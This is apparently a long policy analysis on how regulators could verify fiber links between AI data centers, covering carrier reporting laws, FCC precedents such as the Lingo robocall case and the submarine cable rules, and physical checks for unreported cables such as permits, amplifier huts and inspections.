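Today's penalties are small for this purpose. The FCC can fine a common carrier up to roughly $250,000 for a violation and about $2.5 million for a continuing one, and it normally has to start the case within a year. If a carrier had a 25% chance of being caught, a $2.5 million fine would deter it only from lies worth less than about $0.8 million. The FCC reached its $57 million fine against AT&T by counting many separate violations, but at the same odds even that fine would not deter a carrier that stood to gain $20 million.

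Collecting a fine has also become slower. AT&T and Verizon argued that the FCC could not fine them without a jury, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 for the FCC, according to Inside Global Tech's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Authority to Levy Fines Against Cellphone Carriers* (2026). The Court's reason was that the FCC's orders don't oblige anyone to pay. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Federal Communications Commission v. AT&T, Inc* adds that the agency's factual findings are not conclusive. A carrier that disputed the 40 Tb/s figure could therefore wait for the Justice Department to sue and make its case to a jury from the beginning.

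An accountant's report wouldn't add much protection by itself. A carrier can pay a firm to examine its certificate and issue an assurance report, as companies do for their security controls. The report may give only "limited" assurance, meaning the firm noticed nothing wrong after a fairly light check. It usually restricts who may use it, and the firm's contract caps its liability. Under New York's strict rule, an outsider who relied on a careless report must show that the accountant knew who would rely on it and for what purpose, and acted in a way that showed this knowledge. If the report in the example was addressed only to the carrier's board, the regulator would probably have no claim against the firm, so the regulator should insist on being named as an intended user.

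### Signed statements about telephone callers

American telephone companies already sign statements about their customers' calls millions of times a day under STIR/SHAKEN, a system the FCC requires as a defense against faked caller ID numbers. The company that puts a call onto the network adds a signature with one of three grades. Grade A means that it knows the customer and knows that the customer may use the number. Grade B means that it knows the customer but not whether the customer may use the number. Grade C means that it only received the call from somewhere else. The receiving company checks the signature with public-key cryptography, which proves who signed but not that the grade is right.

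On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received calls with a computer-generated imitation of President Biden's voice. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, Lingo Telecom received the calls from a longtime customer, Life Corporation, and gave them grade A. Lingo thereby vouched for Life Corporation's own customers, whom it didn't deal with. Mondaq's *Lingo Telecom Enters Consent Decree Over Use of AI* reports the FCC's finding that Lingo had not independently checked whether those customers had the right to use the number.

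The FCC (2024) proposed a $2 million fine against Lingo in May, and Lingo settled for $1 million in August. The FCC separately fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million. Under the settlement, Lingo must confirm each customer's identity and type of business from independent records, and may use grade A only in narrower circumstances (Mintz, *Telephone and Texting Compliance News*, 2024).

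The grades would suit fiber links. A carrier that runs the transponders at both ends could grade its statement A. A carrier that leases out dark fiber knows the customer and the two panels but not the equipment behind them, so it would grade its statement B. A carrier that supplied only the middle of a route would grade its statement C. A verifier could then see at once how much of a statement rested on the carrier's own equipment.

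Lingo's mistake would also be easy to repeat, since a carrier that sells to a reseller knows as little about the AI company behind it as Lingo knew about the callers. But the carrier's mistake would be harder to detect. Voters noticed the false calls within hours and complained, and an industry group traces such calls back from one company to the next. An undeclared fiber pair has no recipients who would notice it and complain, so if a carrier wrongly gave a link grade A, the mistake could stand for the length of the lease.

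### Reports on undersea cables

The FCC's annual reports on undersea capacity are closer in content, because companies certify how much capacity they hold. In the 2025 order, available capacity is what the equipment now on the cable supports, including capacity that isn't switched on, and design capacity corresponds to potential capacity. Planned capacity is what the company intends to have two years after the reporting date. A carrier's lease records contain no such figure, and it would give a verifier of AI links early warning of an upgrade.

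The FCC can check the reports against each other to some extent, because one company's sale should appear as another's purchase. The company that holds the license answers for any defect, even if an affiliate files the report. Under the order, a false or inaccurate certification, or a late or incomplete report, is grounds for a fine or loss of the license. "Inaccurate" would seem to cover the honest error in the example above. But when the FCC published the order, it postponed the changes to these reports without setting a date.

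The comparison has limits. A figure for December 31 would miss a link that an operator lit in January and switched off in November. The companies that report also hold licenses they can lose, whereas nobody in the United States needs a federal license to lease a fiber strand between two inland cities.

### Who owns the equipment at the end of the cable

The order's treatment of terminal equipment is the most useful precedent because it deals with customers who light their own fiber. Submarine line terminal equipment, like transponders on land, converts light from the cable into signals for other networks. Someone who leases a dark fiber pair on an undersea cable can attach this equipment and, without any license, obtain what government security reviewers quoted by the FCC call "connectivity comparable to operating their own communications cable." An AI company that leases dark fiber on land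 is in the same position.

In 2025, the FCC decided that an undersea cable legally ends at its terminal equipment, even if that equipment is in a data center far inland. Some companies had wanted the legal end to be a fiber panel or an optical switch in the landing station. A verifier of AI links could copy the FCC's definition, so that a link would end at the device that decodes the light. If an operator then ran its own fiber from the carrier's panel to a third building, the legal end of the link would move to that building.

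The FCC did not know who owned this terminal equipment. It noted that buyers of dark fiber may resell parts of it, so many companies might have terminals on a single fiber. It therefore put off licensing them and ordered a one-time survey first, but in June 2026 it went ahead with licensing before it had done the survey. The FCC's *Accelerating Submarine Cable Deployment* (2026), a draft published three weeks before the vote, had already described the lack of rules for terminal equipment as a significant gap.

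According to Akin's *FCC Adopts New Submarine Cable Licensing Regime* (2026), nearly every owner or operator receives the license automatically. In return, it must file the annual capacity report, maintain a security plan and obey the FCC's rules. Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Establishes New Submarine Cable Licensing Requirements, Seeks Comment on Additional Measures* lists those who don't qualify, including companies under a foreign adversary's control and companies that have made materially false statements about national security in certain dealings with the government. The FCC (2026) put the rules into effect on September 25 but postponed many of them.

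The FCC also made cable owners responsible for some of what their customers do. Owners may not let a customer, or a customer's customer, sign a lease that would give a company on the FCC's list of security threats control of terminal equipment. INCOMPAS (2026), a trade association for network companies, objected in August that cable owners should not have to "police" the owners of terminal equipment. Carriers would probably object too if a law made them certify what an AI company had connected to a leased strand.

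Their objection would be reasonable, and the FCC's new rules for undersea cables suggest an answer. The cable owner reports which fiber pairs it has sold and the equipment owner reports its own capacity, so neither has to vouch for the other. A gap between the two reports prompts an inquiry. The FCC can require this because the Cable Landing License Act of 1921 requires a license to land a cable in the United States. Undersea cables are also few, and they enter the country only at the coast. Inland fiber has far more routes and no equivalent of a landing station, and Congress would have to pass a new law to cover it.

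The FCC has also exempted companies that only own a building where a cable lands, after INCOMPAS argued that data center owners often can't see or control what a cable does. That argument is fair for a landlord who rents out cages, but an AI company that owns both the building and the transponders would need to lose the exemption.

### What a law would have to contain

A reporting duty would require carriers to report every fiber pair, block of spectrum and wavelength that ends at a listed building, whoever ordered it and whether or not it counts as a telecommunications service. Without that last condition, dark fiber might be exempt. The owner of the transponders would separately report the lit capacity. A carrier that found nothing would describe what it had searched, such as customer names, delivery addresses and the records of companies it had bought, because a bare "no link" would not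 reveal a careless search like the one in the example. The timing could follow the existing rule for undersea cables, whose owners must promise to report their leases within 60 days of starting service and every year after that if they want a faster review of their applications.

The AI company would consent in advance by signing a standing request for disclosure, and would require its resellers by contract to sign one too. These requests would satisfy both section 222 and the Stored Communications Act, and would help where a duty to report was in legal doubt. The law should also override the confidentiality clause, and it should override the carrier's promise to give notice where a warning would let an operator hide something.

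Carriers need a safe harbor from lawsuits by customers over answers they were obliged to give. The Stored Communications Act similarly shields a provider that hands over records in accordance with a court order or subpoena. The protection should cover the act of disclosure, not the accuracy of the figure. A carrier that found and corrected an honest mistake within, say, 30 days could escape a penalty. Otherwise it would have a reason to keep quiet about the 75 circuits once it had found them.

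For an audit, an inspector needs the right to see the lease, any side agreements and the splice records, and to enter huts. If accountants examine the reports, the law should name the regulator as an intended user.

Fines should rise with the value of the customer's contract, since a fixed maximum of $2.5 million is small compared with a billion-dollar lease. They should be lowest for errors, higher for carelessness and highest for lying, and an officer of the carrier should personally sign its certificates. Because a carrier can now make the government prove its case to a jury, a regulator would also want a faster remedy, such as treating all of that carrier's certificates as unreliable until an inspector has checked them. One year is too short a deadline for starting a case when a lease lasts 20 years.

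**Cost recovery.** Under the Stored Communications Act, an agency that obtains records generally pays the provider's reasonable costs of finding them. The FCC instead leaves the cost to the companies that report to it. Its 2025 order estimates that a company with ties to a foreign adversary will need 24 hours of staff time, worth about $4,100, to prepare its annual report, and adds a filing fee of $1,445. Reports on AI links would cost more in the first year, when carriers had to match their records to a list of buildings. If the government paid for these reports, it could also use the False Claims Act against a carrier that charged for one it hadn't properly checked, even if the carrier hadn't lied intentionally. The Act covers reckless as well as knowing false claims for federal money, and the carrier could owe three times the government's loss.

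Under a treaty, each country would have to write all of this into its own law, because in most places a treaty doesn't by itself bind a carrier. The treaty would also have to settle where carriers send their reports. The American law against lying to the government covers matters before American authorities, so an executive who sent a false letter straight to a foreign inspectorate might not break it. If carriers reported to their own regulator, which then forwarded the reports, a lie would be a crime at home, but the foreign inspectorate would be relying on a government that might prefer not to prosecute.

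## Links that no carrier could report

A reporting law for carriers would apply only to the fiber that carriers sell. AI companies also own cables, and how these affect the verifier's work depends on whether it is trying to establish coverage or completeness. *Coverage* is the share of the capacity between AI sites that some willing carrier can see. *Completeness* is the claim that nothing is missing, for instance that two sites have no link besides the ones carriers reported.

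### Two honest carriers and a third cable

Suppose an operator has two data centers 200 km apart, joined by three routes. It leases four fiber pairs from one carrier and four from another, and owns a third cable with 24 pairs. Both carriers report truthfully. At 51.2 terabits per second per pair, the verifier calculates a total capacity of 410 terabits per second. Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model would need about three times that, even if each exchange could take a full second, so the verifier concludes that the sites can't train such a model together. But the private cable alone could carry about 1,200 terabits per second, which is just enough.

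Coverage is 8 of 32 pairs, or 25%, but the verifier can't calculate that because it only knows about the 8. Asking more carriers wouldn't help. If fifty others truthfully answered that they had no link between the two sites, the third cable would still be there and the verifier's total would still be 410 terabits. Each carrier can report only on its own network, so the carriers' answers can't show that no other links exist.

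Someone therefore has to count cables without relying on the carriers. Suppose inspectors pick 30 cables at random from all those that enter AI companies' buildings, and the carriers' reports account for every one. At the usual 95% confidence level, this shows only that fewer than about 10% of all the cables are unaccounted for. That is a useful estimate of coverage, but it can't rule out an unreported link between two particular sites, because an operator needs only one cable to make one.

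### Microsoft's AI network

Microsoft has published some figures for its own private network joining its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta. This dedicated network, which Microsoft calls its AI wide-area network (AI WAN), lets both data centers work on the same training run. The sites are roughly 700 miles apart, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*.

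Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* reports that the network has 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber, some newly built and the rest acquired years ago and repurposed. Microsoft's *Infinite scale*, which announced the same site, reports "over 120,000 new fiber miles" delivered across the United States in a year. The two accounts agree only if "new" means new to this network. Neither gives the share of the fiber that carriers built or lit.

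It is also unclear whether Microsoft is counting miles of strand or miles of route. The totals can be very different. Zayo's construction program, for example, averages about 1,900 strands per route mile. If Microsoft means strand miles, 120,000 miles would be enough for only about 170 strands, or 85 pairs, between Wisconsin and Atlanta, with none left for other routes. Those pairs could carry roughly 4.4 petabits per second. If Microsoft means route miles, its AI network would be more than half as long as Zayo's entire North American network, which seems unlikely for fiber that Microsoft put into service so quickly.

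The lit capacity may be much smaller. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, said at a 2025 conference that the AI WAN supports up to 400 terabits per second, according to notes by Lockwood, a specialist in supercomputing. Eight modern fiber pairs could carry that. Guthrie spoke some months before the Atlanta site opened, so the figure may be out of date.

Carriers do supply some of Microsoft's fiber. Microsoft (2024) announced that Lumen would give it dedicated access to existing fiber and install new strands to connect its data centers. The announcement came the year before Guthrie's talk and doesn't mention the AI WAN, so it doesn't show whether Lumen's strands became part of that network. An older Microsoft post describes investing in "private fiber (sometimes called dark fiber)" on metropolitan, land and undersea routes. According to its technical documentation, Microsoft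 "owns and operates" the whole backbone, but a company can operate a backbone on leased strands.

So carriers could probably count many of Microsoft's strands but say little about what runs over them. It is less clear whether they could report the fiber that Microsoft acquired years ago. If it came with a 20-year right of use, the carrier still repairs the cable and has the contract. If Microsoft bought the cable outright, the only outside record may be an old bill of sale, possibly in the files of a company that has since merged with another.

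New cables are easier for carriers to report on, because a carrier that lays one partly for a large customer has to know which strands it has set aside. Lumen said in August 2026 that it was laying fiber for regional networks next to strands reserved by hyperscalers (Neenan, 2026, *AI Buildout Worsening Supply Costs, Permit Worries, ISPs Say*).

### Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI

The evidence on the other large builders is thinner. Lockwood notes that Google trained its Gemini models across several sites, and at least two carriers could tell a verifier something about Google. Verizon leases dark fiber to Google, and IEEE ComSoc's *Lumen launches Multi-Cloud Gateway (MCGW) and expands metro fiber network* (2026) lists Google Cloud among Lumen's partners. Neither fact shows how much of Google's traffic between AI sites uses carriers' fiber.

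Meta runs its own transponders, according to its accounts of its network, so a carrier that leased it strands could report only the strands. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Partners with Lumen* (2024) lists Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, as a Lumen customer, but the service could be anything from office connections to fiber between data centers. xAI built its largest clusters around Memphis, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses xAI's Grok 3 model as its example of training at a single location. Long-haul links may therefore have mattered less for xAI than for the others so far. This evidence is not enough to calculate coverage for any of the four companies.

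Carriers may also be unable to report links between two cloud companies. In September 2026, Microsoft and AWS launched a service that gives customers private connections between the two clouds and is aimed at AI workloads, according to de Looper (2026), in *Microsoft and AWS launch a managed multicloud interconnect*. If the two networks meet inside a shared building, the connection might be a short cable between two cages, which no carrier would have sold. The building's operator would have a record of the cable but no reason to know that it joined two groups of AI chips.

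### Companies without their own backbone

Carriers can probably tell a verifier more about neoclouds, the smaller companies that rent out AI chips. In its announcement with NVIDIA, Zayo claims that neoclouds and AI developers increasingly depend on networks like its own. Zayo is selling that network, but the claim is plausible because a neocloud can't wait for its own cable. Lumen offers some wavelengths within 20 business days, according to IEEE ComSoc, while Lightpath expects to finish its new route of about 392 miles between Columbus and Chicago at the end of 2028, according to Data Centre & Network News' *Lightpath announces new long-haul US fibre route*. When a neocloud buys a wavelength, it uses the service that carriers know the most about, including the lit capacity.

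This advantage may shrink as neoclouds grow. In the opinion piece *Dark Fiber's 3 Barriers of Land Use, Engineering, and Sales*, Carrel argues that any company that needs more than 100 gigabits per second is probably better off with dark fiber, because it can add capacity without paying for each gigabit. He cites research commissioned by the equipment maker Cisco that puts the saving at 46% on long-haul routes. If a neocloud followed this advice, its carrier would no longer know the data rate, only the number of strands.

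Carriers' records would also name the neocloud, not the company that trains a model on its chips. Kryś and colleagues warn that a developer could split one training run among several cloud providers to stay under a legal threshold, and that regulators would struggle to detect this unless the providers shared information. Carriers could help a little by reporting fast links between buildings that belong to different neoclouds.

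### Short links and empty ducts

Many of the links that carriers miss are probably short ones within a metropolitan area. A company can afford to dig its own trench for 20 km but not for 1,000 km, and it needs no outside help if the cable stays on its own land. Microsoft runs its own optical network for its offices, especially its headquarters, and *Boosting our connectivity with our own next-generation optical network* explains that this costs less than leasing from carriers. That network carries employees' traffic, not AI training, but the same saving would apply to a pair of nearby data centers.

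Even where an outside company supplies the fiber, a verifier could overlook it by questioning only national carriers such as Lumen, Zayo and Verizon. Light Source Communications, a small American dark fiber company, is building a metropolitan ring of more than 335 miles in Phoenix and a 240-mile network around Indianapolis. Tulsa Today's *Connecting St. Louis and Tulsa* (2026), which reprints much of the company's announcement, reports that a hyperscaler has signed up as the main tenant of each of the company's networks. Such a verifier would miss these networks, although Light Source could have reported them if it were willing.

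Some companies sell space in an empty duct, and the customer pulls its own cable through it. Lightpath will offer this on its Columbus–Chicago route, alongside dark fiber and wavelengths. The seller knows where the duct runs and who rents it, but not how many strands the customer's cable contains. Extra strands are cheap, so the cable could contain many. The verifier could therefore learn from the seller that a link may exist, but could hardly estimate its capacity.

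### Links that cross borders

Carriers' share of transatlantic capacity seems to be shrinking. Blackman (2026), in *This is the crunch*, reports that the carrier EXA Infrastructure is building a new 500-terabit cable because capacity is running out much earlier than forecast, while hyperscalers hold back capacity for their own AI projects. A carrier that once resold part of a hyperscaler's cable would have known something about it, but when the hyperscaler keeps all the capacity, only it knows how much it uses.

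The FCC's capacity reports make up for some of this, since they apply to whoever holds capacity on a cable that lands in the United States. They don't cover a link between a data center in the Gulf and another in France. An example route from London to Tokyo in Microsoft's documentation runs through France and then across Arabia to India, without touching American territory. A verifier would need a similar reporting rule in every country along such a route, and on some stretches the only carrier may belong to a government that is unwilling to report.

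### Satellites and lasers through the air

Wireless links are a much smaller gap because they carry so little data. Zayo sells connections through the satellite network Starlink as a backup for when fiber fails. Some companies also make laser links that send data through open air between towers or rooftops. Those made by Taara, which began as a project at Alphabet, reach about 20 gigabits per second over distances of up to 20 km. It would take more than 2,500 of these links to match one fiber pair, and 55 to carry the 1.1 terabits per second in the DeepSeek-R1 example. Over 200 km, each of those 55 links would need about nine relay stations.

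Lasers from satellites are faster, but the satellites are rarely in view and clouds block the beam. In 2023, a small NASA satellite sent data to the ground at 200 gigabits per second and delivered 4.8 terabytes in one pass of about five minutes. In the DeepSeek-R1 example, such a pass would carry fewer than four gradients, or less than 40 seconds of training.

Even these links count under the MIRI draft treaty, though, because two Taara links together would exceed its limit of 25 gigabits per second. The FCC licenses radio links to satellites but not laser beams, so a verifier would find no public record of a laser link. An inspector would have to spot the equipment on a roof or a mast, which is easier than finding a buried cable.

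### Training over the ordinary internet

Even honest carriers would be poor witnesses to training in which sites exchange little data, because those sites don't need a special link. With some newer training methods, each site works on its own copy of the model for many steps and only occasionally sends the others a compressed summary of its changes, so an ordinary internet connection can be enough. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) judged this technically feasible even for very large models, but the biggest runs so far had used about a thousandth of the computation of the leading ones. They were growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models, but Epoch AI thought it unlikely that such projects would gather enough chips to catch up this decade. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*,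 is more worried, because his simulation suggests that a determined and well-funded developer could exceed every existing or proposed limit on training in this way. But he based its efficiency estimates on experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters, and he calls the numbers substantially uncertain above 10²⁶ operations. He rates monitoring internet providers' traffic as a very weak defense and puts more trust in chip registries, whistleblowers and inspections.

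### Independent ways to find a missing cable

To find fast links, a verifier can look for traces that their cables leave outside the carriers' records. In the example of the two sites, the question is which of these traces would have revealed the operator's own 24-pair cable.

**Permits and rights of way.** Carrel writes that every route mile of dark fiber needs government approval. Some approvals are routine, but others depend on a local authority's judgment and can take months or years. He advises builders to list every jurisdiction on a route before engineering starts, and a verifier could demand that list. New construction is also slow, so the paperwork should appear long before the link works.

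But the records sit in many offices, and some of the most important ones may be private. Three companies plan a 1,200-mile fiber corridor in the Midwest based on exclusive rights held by one of them, Hawkeye Land Co. (Randall 2026, *1,200-mile fiber corridor to connect 4 major Midwest cities*). A verifier would have to ask that company, as well as the counties, which cables it has allowed. Permits also usually name the builder and the route but not the customer or the number of strands. In the example, a permit would reveal the cable if the operator had dug a new trench along a public road, but there might be no recent permit if it had bought an old cable or pulled a new one through an existing duct.

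**Amplifier huts.** A long link needs amplifiers at predictable spacing, no matter who owns the fiber. Light Source Communications plans eight amplifier sites on its 500-mile route between St. Louis and Tulsa, which makes nine spans of about 89 km each. A verifier who suspected a route could therefore estimate where the huts are. Each hut needs electricity, so the local power company would have a customer there, and a rise in consumption might show that someone was lighting more fiber pairs.

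The 200 km cable in the example would probably need one or two huts. The operator could rent space in an existing hut, which would create a contract, or put its amplifiers in an ordinary building that it owns. Power consumption wouldn't reveal much in a large shared hut, because one customer's amplifiers are a small part of the load. Links shorter than about 150 km may need no huts, so this check misses most metropolitan links.

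**Equipment and cable purchases.** An operator that owns its cable still has to buy transponders. To light all 24 pairs with 64 channels each, it would need about 3,000 transponders, one for each end of 1,536 channels. That order is large enough for a manufacturer to remember. The DeepSeek-R1 example needs only two channels, or four transponders, which would not stand out among the purchases of a large cloud company. According to Microsoft's *Enabling the next wave of cloud*, Azure alone has more than 4 petabits per second of long-distance capacity. That is equivalent to at least 5,000 such channels.

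Cable makers' sales are another possible source of evidence, because supply is tight and big buyers now reserve it in advance. *Zayo locks in fiber supply as AI infrastructure demand intensifies* (Tomás, 2026) reports that Zayo has done so. Yet the private cable in the example contains only about 6,000 fiber miles, or 0.04% of the fiber in Zayo's program. Purchase records can reveal a large private backbone but not a single private cable, and they show who bought the equipment but not where it went. Amplifier purchases are more informative than transponder purchases, because a company that buys many amplifiers is almost certainly building long links.

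**Satellite images.** Rahman notes that the largest data centers are too big and use too much power to hide, and that satellite images can track them. These images would mainly help a verifier of links find the sites. They might also show a fresh trench or a new hut, especially in open country. But they can't show a buried cable once the soil has settled and plants have grown back, or a cable pulled through an old duct. A verifier would need images from the months when the cable was being laid, so it should start archiving them before it suspects anyone.

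Every cable has to enter the building, whoever owns it and whenever it was laid. Data centers usually have a few entrance points, where cables come in from underground vaults and end at panels. An inspector could count the cables and strands at each one and ask the operator to name the supplier of every cable. The carriers' reports would account for two of the three cables in the example. No carrier would have reported the third, so the inspector could measure its length to the first amplifier with a reflectometer and follow its route outside.

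An inspector can find a direct cable between the two data centers by inspecting only one of them, because the cable has to enter both. That halves the work and lets the inspector choose the site where the operator is less prepared. To conclude that no link exists, though, the inspector has to find out where every cable leads. A carrier can confirm that its own cable goes to another city, but a cable to a third building might continue from there to the other data center.

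An inspection could miss a cable that enters through a duct for power or water, or one that joins a legitimate cable at a splice outside the fence. On a campus with many buildings, the inspector should check the perimeter as well as the buildings, because the cable to the other site might enter an office or a warehouse first. An inspection's findings also hold only for the day of the visit. Rahman cites the short-notice inspections that the United States and Russia carried out at each other's nuclear sites, up to 18 a year for each side, as a precedent for visits that leave little time to hide anything. Between visits, seals on the ducts and cameras in the vaults, which nuclear inspectors also use, could show whether anyone had opened an entrance or added a cable.
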